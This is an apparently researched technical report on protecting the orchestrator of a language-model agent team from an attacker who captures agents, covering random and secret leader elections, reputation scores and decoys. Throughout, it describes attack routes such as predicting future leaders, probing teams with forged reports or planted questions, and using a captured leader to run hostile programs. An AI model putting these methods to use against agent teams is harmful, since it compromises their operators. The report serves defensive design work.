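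Participants can't try again for a better number, since their key and the seed determine it, but an attacker might influence the seed. *Algorand* warns that if the previous block directly determined the next leader, an attacker could keep altering one payment in that block until the result suited them. Instead, the leader uses its own key to calculate each new seed from the old one. If the leader produces no valid block, the new seed is a hash of the old one. A captured leader still seems able to choose between these two seeds by publishing its block or withholding it. The attacker can see what numbers the captured agents would get under each seed, but not what the honest agents would get.

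An attacker could also try to cheat by entering the lottery many times. Algorand weights each participant's chances by the money in its account, and *Dandelion* (2021) shows that splitting the money between several accounts gains nothing. An agent team has no obvious equivalent of an account balance, so its operator would have to keep a fixed list of candidates and their keys.

### Lotteries that an attacker can compute in advance

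The lottery's privacy can fail against a mobile attacker who captures an agent, releases it and moves on to another. *Fully Fluctuating Sleepy Consensus from Minimal Assumptions* (Nieto, Efron and colleagues, 2026) analyses this attack in a network where machines come and go. At the end of each stage, every active machine proposes a value and attaches a random number from its verifiable random function. The proposal with the highest number wins.

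In this model, the attacker can't copy a machine's secret key but can use it while controlling the machine. In Nieto and colleagues' protocol, the input to the function is just the number of the next stage, with no fresh seed. An attacker who briefly controls a machine can therefore compute its lottery numbers for many stages ahead and then leave. After doing this on every machine, they can predict every future winner. They could then return to each winner just before its turn, without ever controlling more than a few machines at once.

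With a small change to how machines confirm their messages, Nieto and colleagues keep the guarantee that no two honest machines settle on different values. The attacker can still stop the machines from ever settling on a value, because doing so requires an honest machine to be chosen as leader at some point.

To restore progress, the protocol needs an extra assumption about what Nieto and colleagues call unpredictable machines. A machine counts as unpredictable for a given stage if it has been honest and active throughout the stage before, and if nobody has asked for its lottery number before that earlier stage began. The attacker can't know in advance whether such a machine will win. With n machines in all, it has a chance of at least 1/n, so the probability that no unpredictable machine wins in m stages that each have one is at most

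(1 − 1/n)^m

For ten machines and 100 such stages, this probability is about 1 in 38,000. The theorem requires at least nλ such stages, where λ is a security setting that makes the chance of failure negligible.

Nieto and colleagues call the assumption mild because an attacker is unlikely to have collected every machine's numbers before the draw. That is more convincing for a network of thousands of independently run machines than for four agents with identical software, where a single flaw may give access to all of them. But such a team could also solve the problem more easily, by adding a fresh beacon value to each draw, as Algorand does with its seed, so that the attacker can't compute results early. Nieto and colleagues avoid relying on a beacon because agreeing on one may be as hard as the original problem when machines keep dropping out, but a company's agent team usually has a stable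 membership. The team would have to keep its keys in hardware that prevents the attacker from copying them, or the attacker could calculate the results for every copied key as soon as the beacon value appeared.

### What a fair draw achieves

Suppose the draw is perfectly fair and the attacker has already captured f of the n candidates. Each term then has a captured leader with probability f/n. The chance of at least one captured leader in K terms is

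1 − (1 − f/n)^K

If two of ten agents are captured and the team draws a leader at random each term, each term has a 20 per cent chance of having a captured leader, and the chance of this happening at least once in 20 terms is 98.8 per cent. If the team instead drew one leader at the start and kept it, the chance of having a captured leader would be 20 per cent.

The attacker controls the leader for an average of four terms out of 20, whether the leader is permanent or rotates. With a permanent leader, the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of controlling all 20 terms and otherwise controls none, while with rotation they almost always control a few. Whether rotation helps depends on how many terms the attacker needs to do the damage.

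| Bad terms the attacker needs, out of 20 | Chance with a new draw each term | Chance with one permanent random leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 20% |
| 4 | 58.9% | 20% |
| 6 | 19.6% | 20% |
| 8 | 3.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 20% |

In this example, rotation helps only when the attacker needs six or more of the 20 terms. It is therefore useful against harm that builds up over time, such as slowly biasing a long-running estimate or copying a huge database in small portions. When one term is enough, for example to run a hostile program or email out a password, rotation makes the harm almost five times as likely. Many of the worst things an orchestrator can do need only one term, and Mao and colleagues found that the harm usually remains afterwards.

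A larger team only delays the problem. If one agent out of 100 is captured and each term lasts six minutes, the chance that the captured agent has led at least one term passes 50 per cent after 69 terms, or just under seven hours.

This comparison understates the benefit of rotation, because the 20 per cent figure for a permanent leader assumes that the attacker captures no other agents after the draw. Against an adaptive attacker, a team that redraws faster than the takeover time does much better than one that never redraws, even for harm that a captured leader can do in a single term. But if the attacker keeps every agent they capture, f keeps growing, and random choice only delays the point when every possible leader has been captured.

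The formula also assumes that the attacker controls only some of the agents. If one forged report misleads every candidate, it hardly matters which of them leads.

### Rotating leaders in practice

Two engineering studies have tested changes of leader under attack, though neither draws the leader at random and neither uses language-model agents.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026) trained a system that recognises indoor fires in camera images. Five computers each trained on their own images and sent updates to a coordinator, which combined them into a shared model. One of the five was malicious and sent corrupted updates. The coordinator tracked how far each computer's updates drifted from the rest and permanently excluded any computer whose updates drifted too far.

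In one version, a fixed server coordinated the work. In the other, the five computers took turns coordinating, and each passed the model and the record of suspicious behaviour to the next. Computers that had been excluded or had recently failed to respond could not take a turn. With no attack, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on fire and non-fire images) was 0.9575 with the fixed server and 0.9565 with rotation. Excluding a stealthy attacker that partly reversed its updates took 16.7 rounds with the fixed server and 16.0 with rotation.

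Rotation removed the dependence on one server with almost no loss of accuracy, but it also gave the attacker a chance to lead. Both versions detected a subtler attack after an average of 6.3 rounds. With rotation, the malicious computer became coordinator once before it was excluded, though accuracy was the same as with the fixed server, 0.9545. Argyrou and colleagues point out that a fixed server would never have given the attacker this role. An attacker that stays undetected for 16 rounds in a group of five would get about three turns as coordinator.

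The result fits the arithmetic. One bad term does little damage because training takes many rounds, and later honest rounds can correct a slightly harmful one. The five attacks also corrupted only the updates that a computer sent in. None was designed to exploit the coordinator's powers, for instance by rewriting the model or the record before the handover. The malicious computer was the same one throughout, so the tests did not cover an attacker who could choose new targets. Because the turns followed a fixed order, such an attacker would have known exactly when each computer was due to lead.

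*From Static to Adaptive Defense* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated swarm of five drones. A ground station sends commands to a leader drone, which relays them to the other four. The attacker floods or jams drones or radio links to silence them. The most capable version of the attacker, called "greedy" in the paper, targets the current leader or its most important link. Each attack lasts 15 seconds, and the attacker needs 5 seconds of reconnaissance before choosing another target.

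The swarm can respond by switching to another leader, sending messages by another route or changing radio frequency, each of which takes one second. The drones learn through trial and error when to use each response. Zhou and colleagues found that, against the greedy attacker, an average of 99.96 per cent of drones stayed connected when the attacker flooded drones and 93.67 per cent when it jammed links. With four other defences, the average under link jamming was between 73.6 and 79.1 per cent. The swarm usually recovered from flooding attacks in about a second, whereas the slowest rival method took 18.7 seconds against the greedy attacker.

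These figures are encouraging about speed, since a defender who moves in one second has a large advantage over an attacker who needs 20. But leader switching was not tested on its own. In the simulation, an attack only works while the attacker and the target are on the same frequency, so changing frequency stops it no matter which drone leads, and much of the benefit may come from that. The attacker also never takes over a drone or issues false commands, and a drone can take over the relay role far more easily than a new orchestrator can absorb the plan and history of a complicated task.

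### Choosing leaders by reputation

A fair draw doesn't use any information about the candidates. It makes little sense to give an agent that has recently sent forged messages the same chance of leading as the others. In *TRM-Raft*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses past behaviour to decide who may lead.

The design starts from Raft, a protocol that many databases and cloud services use to elect a leader and keep identical records. Raft tolerates crashes but not Byzantine faults, in which a server may lie or otherwise break the protocol. When a leader disappears, each server waits for a random time between 150 and 300 milliseconds and then asks the others for their votes. Nobody can check that a server chose its waiting time at random, so a malicious server can always take the shortest wait and claim a falsely high term number, which obliges the others to vote for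 it. A verifiable random function closes this kind of loophole by requiring proof that the random number was generated correctly.

*TRM-Raft* gives each server a score between 0 and 1 based on reports from the others, with a bad action counting three times as much as a good one. It halves a candidate's score if the candidate's term number jumps by more than twice the group's average. Servers that score below 0.5 cannot vote or lead. Users also sign their commands, so the other servers can detect if a leader has altered one.

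With 40 per cent of the servers malicious, ordinary Raft had a malicious leader up to 80 per cent of the time, and *TRM-Raft*, which elects leaders by reputation, had one less than 5 per cent of the time. Choosing the leader at random would give 40 per cent, which is half of ordinary Raft's highest rate and at least eight times *TRM-Raft*'s. Zhang and colleagues estimate that *TRM-Raft*'s rate would be about 18 per cent without the signatures. Even at 5 per cent per term, the chance of at least one malicious leader in 20 independent terms would be 64 per cent, so harm that needs only one term remains a danger.

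A server's reputation score falls only after others notice its bad behaviour. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a server with a high score can do serious damage once before its score falls. The system also works only if most of the servers reporting on any behaviour are honest.

Limiting the draw to agents with high scores improves the quality of leaders but makes them easier to predict. All registered servers can read the scores in *TRM-Raft*, so an attacker who has captured one of them can see which servers are eligible. Suppose an attacker captures two agents in a team of ten. If leaders are drawn equally from all ten, the captured agents lead in 20 per cent of terms, whichever two they are. If leaders are drawn at random from the three agents with the best scores, captured agents that have already misbehaved and fallen out of the top three never lead. But an attacker who can read the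 scores and choose new targets would capture two of the top three, and would then lead in 67 per cent of terms.

A reasonable compromise is to use reputation only to exclude agents that have clearly misbehaved, then draw equally among the rest. If a team of ten excludes two agents and the attacker captures two of the remaining eight, the captured agents lead in 25 per cent of terms, only slightly more than the 20 per cent they would lead with all ten in the draw. The operator might also exclude weaker models from the start, because an equal draw only makes sense if every candidate can do the orchestrator's job.

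Scoring language-model agents would be harder than scoring servers. In a server cluster, a falsely high term number is easy to spot, and a user's signature proves whether the leader has changed a command. An orchestrator writes its own instructions, so its workers have no signed original to compare them with, and a harmful instruction may look like an ordinary step in the plan.

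## Can a leader be chosen without anyone else learning who it is?

A private lottery hides its winner, but it may produce several winners or none. *Single Secret Leader Election* (Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, 2020) defines a stricter procedure in which a group picks exactly one leader at random, only the leader knows the result, and the leader can later prove to everyone that it won. The election must also work when many registered candidates send no messages, since an attacker could otherwise stop it by silencing a few of them.

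The definition has three requirements. Uniqueness means that at most one candidate can prove it won a given election, even if captured candidates invent their proofs after seeing the honest ones. An election may still end without a leader, because a captured winner can keep quiet. Fairness means that each of n candidates wins with probability 1/n, so an attacker who has captured c of them wins with probability c/n. Unpredictability means that an attacker who doesn't control the winner can do no better at identifying it than guessing at random among the uncaptured candidates.

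### How the other candidates protect the leader

Cryptographers test unpredictability with an imaginary game, which Christ, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Accountable Secret Leader Election*, spell out. The attacker chooses c candidates, receives their secrets and watches as many elections as it likes, including the proofs that honest winners publish. In one last election, the honest candidates reveal nothing and the attacker names a suspect. If none of the captured candidates won, the guess may be right with a probability of at most

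1 / (n − c)

plus a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography.

Suppose an attacker has captured three of ten candidates and can see that none of them was chosen. That leaves seven suspects, so a guess has a 14 per cent chance of being right. Every further capture removes a suspect and raises that chance.

The attacker may also win outright. A captured candidate wins 30 per cent of these elections, and in the other 70 per cent one guess in seven is right, which adds 10 per cent. An attacker who can silence or capture one more candidate therefore gets the leader 40 per cent of the time. With m extra targets, the chance is

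c/n + (n − c)/n × m/(n − c) = (c + m)/n

This is the best that secrecy can achieve. If the team announces its leader in advance, one extra target is enough every time.

| Candidates | Already captured | Chance that a guess is right, if no captured candidate won | Overall chance of getting the leader with one extra target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
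| 10 | 3 | 14% | 40% |
| 100 | 30 | 1.4% | 31% |

Secrecy protects a large team much better than a small one. In a team of four with one captured member, the attacker gets the leader half the time.

### An election with four candidates

The most practical of the three designs that Boneh and colleagues proposed hides the candidates in a shuffled list. It relies on raising a number to a secret power and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which is easy to do but very hard to reverse. The example below divides by 23 so that a reader can check it by hand, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret power from the result.

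1. Each candidate registers a disguised secret. It picks a secret number k and a random number r, and publishes the pair (u, v), where u is 2 to the power r and v is u to the power k. Candidate A has the secret 3 and picks r = 4. Its first number is 2⁴ = 16. Its second is 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 2, so A publishes (16, 2).
2. The candidates shuffle the list and disguise it again. Whoever shuffles puts the pairs in a random order and raises both numbers in each pair to a fresh random power. If that power is 5 for A's pair, (16, 2) becomes (6, 9). The link between the two numbers survives, because 6³ = 216 leaves a remainder of 9.
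3. A random beacon draws a position in the list. Suppose it draws the third.
4. Each candidate privately tests the pair at that position. It raises the first number to its own secret power and checks whether it gets the second.
5. The winner reveals its secret when it is ready to lead, and anyone can repeat the test.

| Candidate | Secret | Pair at registration | Pair after shuffling | New position | Own test on the third pair, (6, 9) |
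|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (16, 2) | (6, 9) | 3 | 6³ gives 9, a match |
| B | 5 | (4, 12) | (18, 3) | 4 | 6⁵ gives 2 |
| C | 7 | (18, 6) | (2, 13) | 1 | 6⁷ gives 3 |
| D | 2 | (13, 8) | (8, 18) | 2 | 6² gives 13 |

The example uses a single shuffle, but in the actual design each candidate shuffles the list when it joins. A captured candidate can follow the pairs through its own shuffle but not through an honest candidate's, so each honest candidate's shuffle hides its own pair among the others. After revealing its secret, the winner needs a new secret and another shuffle to stand again.

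A dishonest shuffler might drop or replace a pair, so each shuffler attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the new list contains the same secrets as the old one without revealing the order. According to *Secret Leader Election*, the security firm HashCloak's notes on the paper, candidates can skip the proof when lists are short and simply check that their own pair is still there. Two captured candidates might also register the same secret, so that both could claim the same victory. To expose such duplicates, Boneh and colleagues have each candidate derive two numbers from one master secret, hide one in its pair and publish the other as a tag. Two registrations with the same secret then have the same tag.

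### Cheaper shuffles and later designs

Sending a whole new list for every newcomer and every winner uses a lot of bandwidth when there are thousands of candidates. Boneh and colleagues suggest splitting the list into groups of about √n and shuffling each new entry into just one group. The beacon still draws from the whole list, but everyone can see which group the winning position belongs to. With 100 candidates, the leader is hidden among 10. An attacker who has captured five other members of that group can guess the leader correctly one time in five, compared with one in 95 under the full shuffle. An attacker who only wants to silence the leader can flood 10 agents instead of 100.

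Assigning newcomers to groups at random makes it harder for an attacker to fill one group with captured candidates, but an adaptive attacker who can see the groups could still concentrate on one of them. A small team also has little reason to accept this loss of secrecy, because its full list would be small. *Efficient and Universally Composable Single Secret Leader Election from Pairings* estimates that a full list for 16,384 candidates takes about 1 megabyte, or 64 bytes per candidate. At that rate, a list for ten agents would take about 640 bytes, plus the proof.

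Catalano and colleagues' design leaves the list of candidates public and encrypts the draw instead. Each candidate holds a key tied to a number. A small committee, chosen at random, jointly encrypts a random number that no member knows, and only the candidate whose key matches can recognise it. For 16,384 candidates, an election requires about 1.6 megabytes of messages, but only 34 kilobytes have to go on the blockchain permanently. The setup takes 252 megabytes, and the group has to repeat it from time to time if many new candidates join. If 50 newcomers joined before each of 100 elections, this design would add 5.9 megabytes to the blockchain, compared with 6.2 gigabytes for the full shuffle. They also prove that their design stays secure when it runs alongside other protocols, which the 2020 definition doesn't guarantee.

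*Homomorphic Sortition* also encrypts the draw. The candidates calculate with encrypted numbers to select one candidate's secret, then jointly decrypt a token that only that candidate can claim. The method makes no assumption about how long messages take, and winners don't have to register again, so a team can hold many elections in advance. Both features would suit agents with unpredictable response times. The method can also choose a series of leaders with no repeats, but this is risky for a small team because once three of four agents have led, everyone knows who comes next.

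The drawback is heavy computation. Wang and Zhang, in *Qelect*, calculate that the number of encrypted multiplications in *Homomorphic Sortition* grows with the square of the number of candidates. In their own design, published in 2025, it grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Their design also resists quantum computers, which could recover the secrets behind a shuffled list. With up to 2,048 candidates, each machine finishes its share of the encrypted calculation within seconds. In a trial with 128 candidates, each machine sent 983 kilobytes to every other machine, compared with an estimated 8.38 megabytes for an earlier quantum-resistant shuffle. Wang and Zhang estimate that *Qelect* is at least 100 times faster than that shuffle overall, but they had to calculate the shuffle's speed because nobody had built it.

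*Qelect* is less attractive for an agent team. Each machine's calculations take 100 to 1,000 times longer than those estimated for ordinary shuffles, and every candidate has to stay online, so one silent agent blocks the election. The tested version relies on a trusted party to hand out the keys. Its resistance to quantum computers matters little here unless the attacker already has one, because the leader soon reveals itself.

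These comparisons don't show whether a design withstands an adaptive attacker, one that chooses its targets as it goes. In the original game, the attacker picks all its targets before the first election. *Adaptively Secure Single Secret Leader Election from DDH* (Catalano, Fiore and Giunta, 2022) strengthens the shuffle against adaptive attackers. As Wang and Zhang describe it, the design keeps a second list through which candidates update their secrets, so capturing a candidate reveals nothing about its part in other elections. Against the attackers that agent teams are likely to face, this improvement is more useful than quantum resistance.

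| Design | Communication for each election | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle (Boneh and colleagues) | A new list of n entries | A new shuffle for every newcomer and winner |
| Shuffle in groups (Boneh and colleagues) | A new list of about √n entries | Everyone knows the leader's group |
| Pairings (Catalano and colleagues) | Grows with the number of captured candidates the system must tolerate | Large setup |
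| *Homomorphic Sortition* | Grows in proportion to n | Heavy computation on encrypted data |
| *Qelect* (Wang and Zhang) | Grows in proportion to n | One silent candidate blocks the election |

### Winners who cheat or stay silent

In the shuffle-based designs, a captured leader can attack the next election. *Mobius* (Dou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the winner has to publish a freshly shuffled list, and nothing stops it from making two. Suppose the captured leader, A, sends one valid list to B and another to C. The beacon then draws position 2, which belongs to B on one list and to D on the other. B and D can each prove to a different part of the team that they won.

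Dou and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections in each of several small groups, which were close in size to agent teams. When two of seven members were captured, between 13.3 and 19.3 per cent of elections produced more than one leader, depending on how members chose between conflicting messages. When two of five were captured, about 26 per cent did. Some other elections produced no leader, or one that only part of the group recognised.

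In *Mobius*, each leader commits in advance to the random numbers for its next shuffle, so only one new list can pass the check. If a leader sends conflicting lists or none at all, the group keeps using the old list, on which the leader has already revealed its own position. An agent team could probably use a simpler method, in which each new list needs votes from three out of four members. One captured agent then can't get two lists accepted. The vote adds a round of messages, which takes very little time compared with a call to a language model.

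Silence is harder to deal with. When a secretly elected leader fails to appear, Christ and colleagues note, the other candidates have no way of finding out who it was. For an agent team, this means that nobody knows which agent to restart or investigate. Christ and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Each candidate locks its secret in a puzzle that takes a known time to solve, so anyone can identify the missing leader after that delay.
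- Candidates have to reveal their results from all past elections before they can claim a new victory or withdraw their deposit.
- A quorum of candidates can jointly recover the secret of a leader that didn't appear.

The quorum seems the most natural choice for a company's own agents, which have no deposits to lose. But an attacker who takes over enough agents to form that quorum can identify every leader in advance.

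### The value of exactly one winner, and Ethereum's plans

Much of the interest in these elections comes from blockchains, where rival leaders waste work and split the network. Azouvi and Cappelletti (2021), in *Private Attacks in Longest Chain Proof-of-stake Protocols with Single Secret Leader Elections*, calculated how much it helps to have exactly one winner per round instead of one on average. In their model of a large lottery with one winner on average, 37 per cent of rounds have no winner and 26 per cent have several. An attacker can build its own chain of blocks in private and publish it if it grows at least as long as the honest one, so users have to wait before they treat a payment as final.

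With exactly one winner per round, the wait is about 25 per cent shorter when the attacker controls a quarter or a third of the participants. If the attacker controls 33 per cent and the chance of a successful attack must be at most one in a trillion, the wait falls from 550 rounds to 400. The benefit is larger if the attacker can also influence the draw by withholding blocks. In that case, the blockchain stays secure with up to 36 per cent of participants under the attacker's control, instead of 26 per cent.

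These figures come from a mathematical model, not from a running blockchain. They also don't depend on secrecy, since Azouvi and Cappelletti say the results would hold for a single leader chosen in public. The percentages don't carry over to an orchestrated team, because it doesn't build competing chains. Having a single winner still matters there because two orchestrators could send the code executor conflicting orders.

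Ethereum is the best-known potential user. In 2022, a developer proposed Whisk, a version of the shuffle adapted to Ethereum's network, which later became the formal improvement proposal EIP-7441. Christ and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Ethereum did not yet use secret elections. In February 2026, Dou and colleagues still described them as planned, and wrote that Ethereum chose leaders using a random value recorded on the blockchain. Whisk therefore remained a proposal, and the performance figures for these designs come mostly from estimates, simulations and prototypes.

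### One message or a whole term

A blockchain leader can do its whole job with one message. Christ and colleagues describe a model called "you only speak once", in which the leader deletes its signing key just before it publishes. An attacker who then learns who the leader was can't use it, because it can no longer sign anything for that turn.

An orchestrator has to keep its key because it gives instructions throughout its term. As with a private lottery, anyone who sees its first instruction learns that it is in charge, and from then on it is as exposed as a leader chosen in public.

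The investment firm a16z's research site, in a16z crypto's *Leader Election from Randomness Beacons and Other Strategies*, describes a secret election as one that gives the attacker no notice. A public draw held immediately before the term also gives no notice, so secrecy helps an orchestrator only during the time it works silently before its first instruction. Call this time S. In the earlier model, with a term of length T and a takeover time D, the attacker's share of the term becomes

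(T − S − D) / T

If terms last 20 minutes and a takeover takes 10, an attacker controls the leader for 50 per cent of the term after a public draw. A secret election reduces this to 30 per cent if the leader plans silently for 4 minutes, but only to 47.5 per cent if it sends its first instruction after 30 seconds. If terms last 6 minutes, the attacker never gains control under either method. For most agent teams, shortening the term would probably help more than adding a secret election, and be easier.

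An attacker who has captured only the code executor, and can't see the team's other messages, may not learn who the leader is until the leader asks the executor to run the program. But an attacker who can read the shared log or the network traffic can identify the leader as soon as it sends its first instruction.

Unlike a public draw, a secret election lets the team choose the next leader well before the term begins without exposing it. That agent can then follow the task and prepare. The handover would also have to protect the secret. If the old leader sent its memory and permissions to only one agent, anyone watching would know who came next. Sending the memory to every candidate would hide the successor, but any captured candidate would get a copy. Sending the permissions to every candidate would be worse, because a captured one could use them, so the new leader would probably have to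 claim them when it revealed itself.

Language-model agents may also give the secret away themselves. An agent with access to the result might mention in a message that it has won, or say so in reply to a planted question about who will lead next. The secret key should therefore stay in ordinary software outside the model, and that software should give the model its role only when the term starts. There seems to be no published test of whether language-model agents can keep such a secret.

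A team could copy the blockchain model more closely by electing a new leader for every instruction. Each leader would read the whole shared record, give one order, delete its key for that turn and step down, so an attacker could learn its identity only after it had finished. But the repeated reading takes time and money, and each extra draw gives captured agents another chance to lead. If one candidate in ten is captured and the attacker captures no others during the task, electing a leader for each of six instructions, rather than one for the whole task, raises the chance of at least one captured leader from 10 to 47 per cent.

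## Can decoys hide a leader that must keep giving instructions?

A secret election hides the leader only until it sends its first instruction. To stay hidden for the rest of its term, the leader needs decoys, which are other agents that an attacker can't easily tell from the leader while both are working. Most experiments on this come from robotics, where a group of robots follows the one that knows the route.

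### How behaviour gives a leader away

Even if the agents in the river-records team encrypt their messages, the orchestrator stands out to an attacker who can see who messages whom and when. It sends the first message after the user's request, the workers address their reports to it, and a worker usually starts a new task just after hearing from it.

An attacker who can read the agents' messages can find the leader more easily. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on a tool for diagnosing faults in agent teams, describes the orchestrator's messages as a compact summary of the whole system's progress. Agents that browse the web or write code have little reason to write such summaries.

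Researchers can measure how much one agent's behaviour affects another's with transfer entropy. It asks how much better an observer can predict agent X's next move by looking at agent Y as well as at X's own past. In simplified form, the amount for a single move is

log₂ [ p(X's next move, given X's past and Y) / p(X's next move, given X's past) ]

If looking at Y raises the probability of the move X actually makes from 0.25 to 0.5, the transfer from Y to X is one bit. If looking at Y doesn't change the probability, the transfer is zero.

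*Information Transfer in Swarms with Leaders* (Sun, Rossi and colleagues, 2014) applied this measure to a simulated swarm in which 15 per cent of the members were covert leaders. The leaders' goal was to move right, but the rest of the swarm treated them like any other member, and nobody could pick them out by eye. The clearest difference was that leaders received less information than followers did, presumably because their own goal partly determined how they moved.

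Sun and colleagues already knew who the leaders were and compared averages for the two groups, so their result shows that a clue exists, but not that an attacker could use it to find a particular leader. An orchestrator might show the reverse pattern, since its next instruction depends heavily on its workers' reports. Either pattern would help an attacker if the leader differed consistently from the decoys.

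### Robot teams that disguise their leader

*An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams* (Zheng, Panerati and colleagues, 2019) simulated nine identical quadcopters, only one of which knew the route. The others stayed together by reacting to their neighbours. A neural network acted as the attacker and tried to identify the leader from every drone's exact position over five seconds. When the drones used hand-tuned flight controls, the network was right 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a random guess.

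Zheng and colleagues then made the flock and the observer compete. An evolutionary search varied 15 control settings, including the leader's starting position, and favoured settings that made the flock fly well and the observer fail to identify the leader. They retrained the observer on recent flights after each of 50 rounds. The search ran 1,500 simulated flights over straight, wavy and zigzag routes, and found settings that hid the leader better while the flock still flew well. The disguised flocks tended to fly slightly slower and less smoothly, and leaders seemed harder to hide on straight stretches.

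The disguise worked less well on people. *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deka, Luo and colleagues, 2021) adapted the 2019 method to a simpler task with a single destination. For each method tested, about 30 people watched 50 videos each of the robots. The 2019 method hid the leader less well than training the team to reach its goal with no attempt at disguise. In one example from the paper, the leader is clearly ahead of the others.

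Deka and colleagues trained their own disguise in three stages:

1. Six simulated robots learned by trial and error to reach a destination that only the leader knew.
2. A neural network learned to identify the leader from recordings of these robots. It was right 99 per cent of the time.
3. A new team learned the same task, but every robot lost points whenever the network named the true leader.

The new leader travelled inside the group, and sometimes a follower appeared to be in front. The robots still reached their destinations but performed slightly worse, and the same controls worked in a team of 12. Human observers were less accurate and less confident with this team than with any of the three alternatives.

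The network in the third stage had been trained only on undisguised teams, and Deka and colleagues describe no further training against the disguise. The human observers were also seeing the disguise for the first time. An attacker with recordings of disguised runs, labelled with the true leader, might be considerably better at identifying the leader.

These observers only watched, but Bachoumas and Artemiadis (2025), in *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies*, trained a robot to enter a swarm, push against its members and watch how the group reacted. The robot starts by giving every member the same probability of being the leader and updates these probabilities as it interacts with them. After training in simulated swarms of 15, it found the leader among 19 robots in 75.8 per cent of 1,000 runs, where a random guess would succeed in about 5 per cent. It still succeeded in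 70.7 per cent of runs when the swarm could move faster than the robot.

The method also worked with real robots. In one run with seven robots, the prober lost sight of two followers partway through. The probability it assigned to the true leader fell from 93 to 40.7 per cent, then recovered as it continued probing.

Bachoumas and Artemiadis didn't test the prober against a swarm trained to disguise its leader. Their simulated leader also influenced every follower, however far away, which probably made it easier to find. The results therefore don't show that the 2021 disguise would fail, but a disguise tested only on passive observers may give defenders false confidence.

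An attacker could probe language-model agents in much the same way. They could send a false report to one suspected leader and see whether the workers change course, or delay a suspect's messages and see whether the whole team waits. Decoys would pass these tests only if the team visibly reacted to them too.

### Counting useful decoys

A team of five candidates has four decoys in name, but their value depends on what the attacker believes. Suppose all five look equally likely at first. One then responds to the user's request before the others, and the true leader is six times as likely to do this as any particular decoy. The attacker's belief in that candidate rises to

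6 / (6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.6

and each of the others falls to 0.1.

Much weaker clues can have the same effect if there are enough of them. If each instruction favours the true leader over each decoy by a factor of only 1.2, and the clues are independent, the attacker's belief in the true leader reaches 61 per cent after 10 instructions and 91 per cent after 20. An orchestrator gives the attacker another clue with every instruction, unlike a leader that sends only one message.

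Entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all the candidates, is a common measure of the attacker's remaining uncertainty. If the attacker gives five candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.77 bits, the same as for about 3.4 (2^1.77) equally likely candidates. But the attacker's best single guess is right 60 per cent of the time, so against an attacker with only one attempt, the team is no safer than if it had about 1.7 (1 / 0.6) equally likely candidates.

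| What the attacker can do | Measure that suits this attacker | Beliefs of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Five equally likely candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack one candidate | Highest belief | 60% success | 20% success |
| Attack two candidates at once | Sum of the two highest beliefs | 70% success | 40% success |
| Attack one after another until the leader falls | Average number of attacks | 2.0 | 3.0 |
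| Test whole groups of candidates | Entropy | 1.77 bits | 2.32 bits |

Entropy is a suitable measure when the attacker can narrow the field before choosing a target, for example by cutting several candidates off from the network and seeing whether work stops. It gives a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no tests needed to find the leader. With the uneven beliefs, the attacker's best plan is to test the most likely candidate first and then keep halving the other four, which takes 1.8 tests on average.

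An attacker who takes over candidates one at a time uses up part of the leader's term with each attack. Suppose a term lasts 30 minutes, each takeover needs 10, and the attacker knows at once whether they have the right agent. If they know the leader from the start, they control it for 67 per cent of the term. That falls to an average of 43 per cent with the uneven beliefs above, and 20 per cent with five equally likely candidates. Good decoys could therefore help a great deal if the attacker learns nothing more while attacking.

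A defender can't see how strongly an attacker suspects each agent, but can train observers on recorded runs and measure how often they find the leader. This test can miss a visible leader, since the 2019 flock shows that a team can fool its own observer while people still easily spot the leader. The highest probability assigned to any one agent is probably the safest figure to plan around, because a correct first guess may be enough for the attacker to run a hostile program.

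### What decoy orchestrators would need

Nobody seems to have published a trial of decoy orchestrators among language-model agents. The closest experiment, *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026), hides which agents send messages to which. It assumes that an attacker has obtained the text of the messages, in order, and wants to work out these links. The defence adds fake links by prompting agents to write extra messages to other agents, based on the sender's real output and what the receiver has already read. Before using a fake link, it checks how much the link changes the receiver's answer, and it chooses the least disruptive ones.

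An attack's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is higher when it finds more real links and names fewer false ones. Fake links cut the best attack's score from over 0.87 to 0.62, and the score of an attack using GPT-5.4 from over 0.62 to below 0.38. Attackers who tried to remove the fakes first did even worse, because they also removed many genuine messages. The best attack scored 0.50 after a language model filtered the messages, and 0.49 after the messages least similar to the task were removed.

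The first three fake links added about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Three more added another 1,000 but brought a smaller improvement. Task accuracy mostly held up, except on a set of graduate-level science questions in the star layout, which most resembles an orchestrated team. Accuracy there fell by about two percentage points with both models tested, and the experiment couldn't rule out a loss of more than five points. Both models were small, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

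These results show that language models can write fake messages that are hard to filter out by content, but not that those messages would keep an attacker from finding the orchestrator. In a team with one orchestrator and four workers, the orchestrator has four real links and each worker has one. Even if all three fake links involved the same worker, that worker would have only four links, the same as the orchestrator. An attacker could get many links wrong and still identify the orchestrator.

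Cheung and colleagues also describe a rival defence, MIRAGE, which shows the attacker a false structure while the agents use the real one. It works only if the defender can rewrite or suppress the messages the attacker sees. An attacker who reads an agent's memory directly would bypass it.

A fake message in *Illusion* only has to be harmless to read. A decoy orchestrator would have to send false instructions, which is harder because instructions are meant to be acted on. To be convincing, the decoy would also have to refer to the latest reports and respond to errors as a real leader would. It would therefore need much of the leader's information, which gives an attacker more places to steal that information from.

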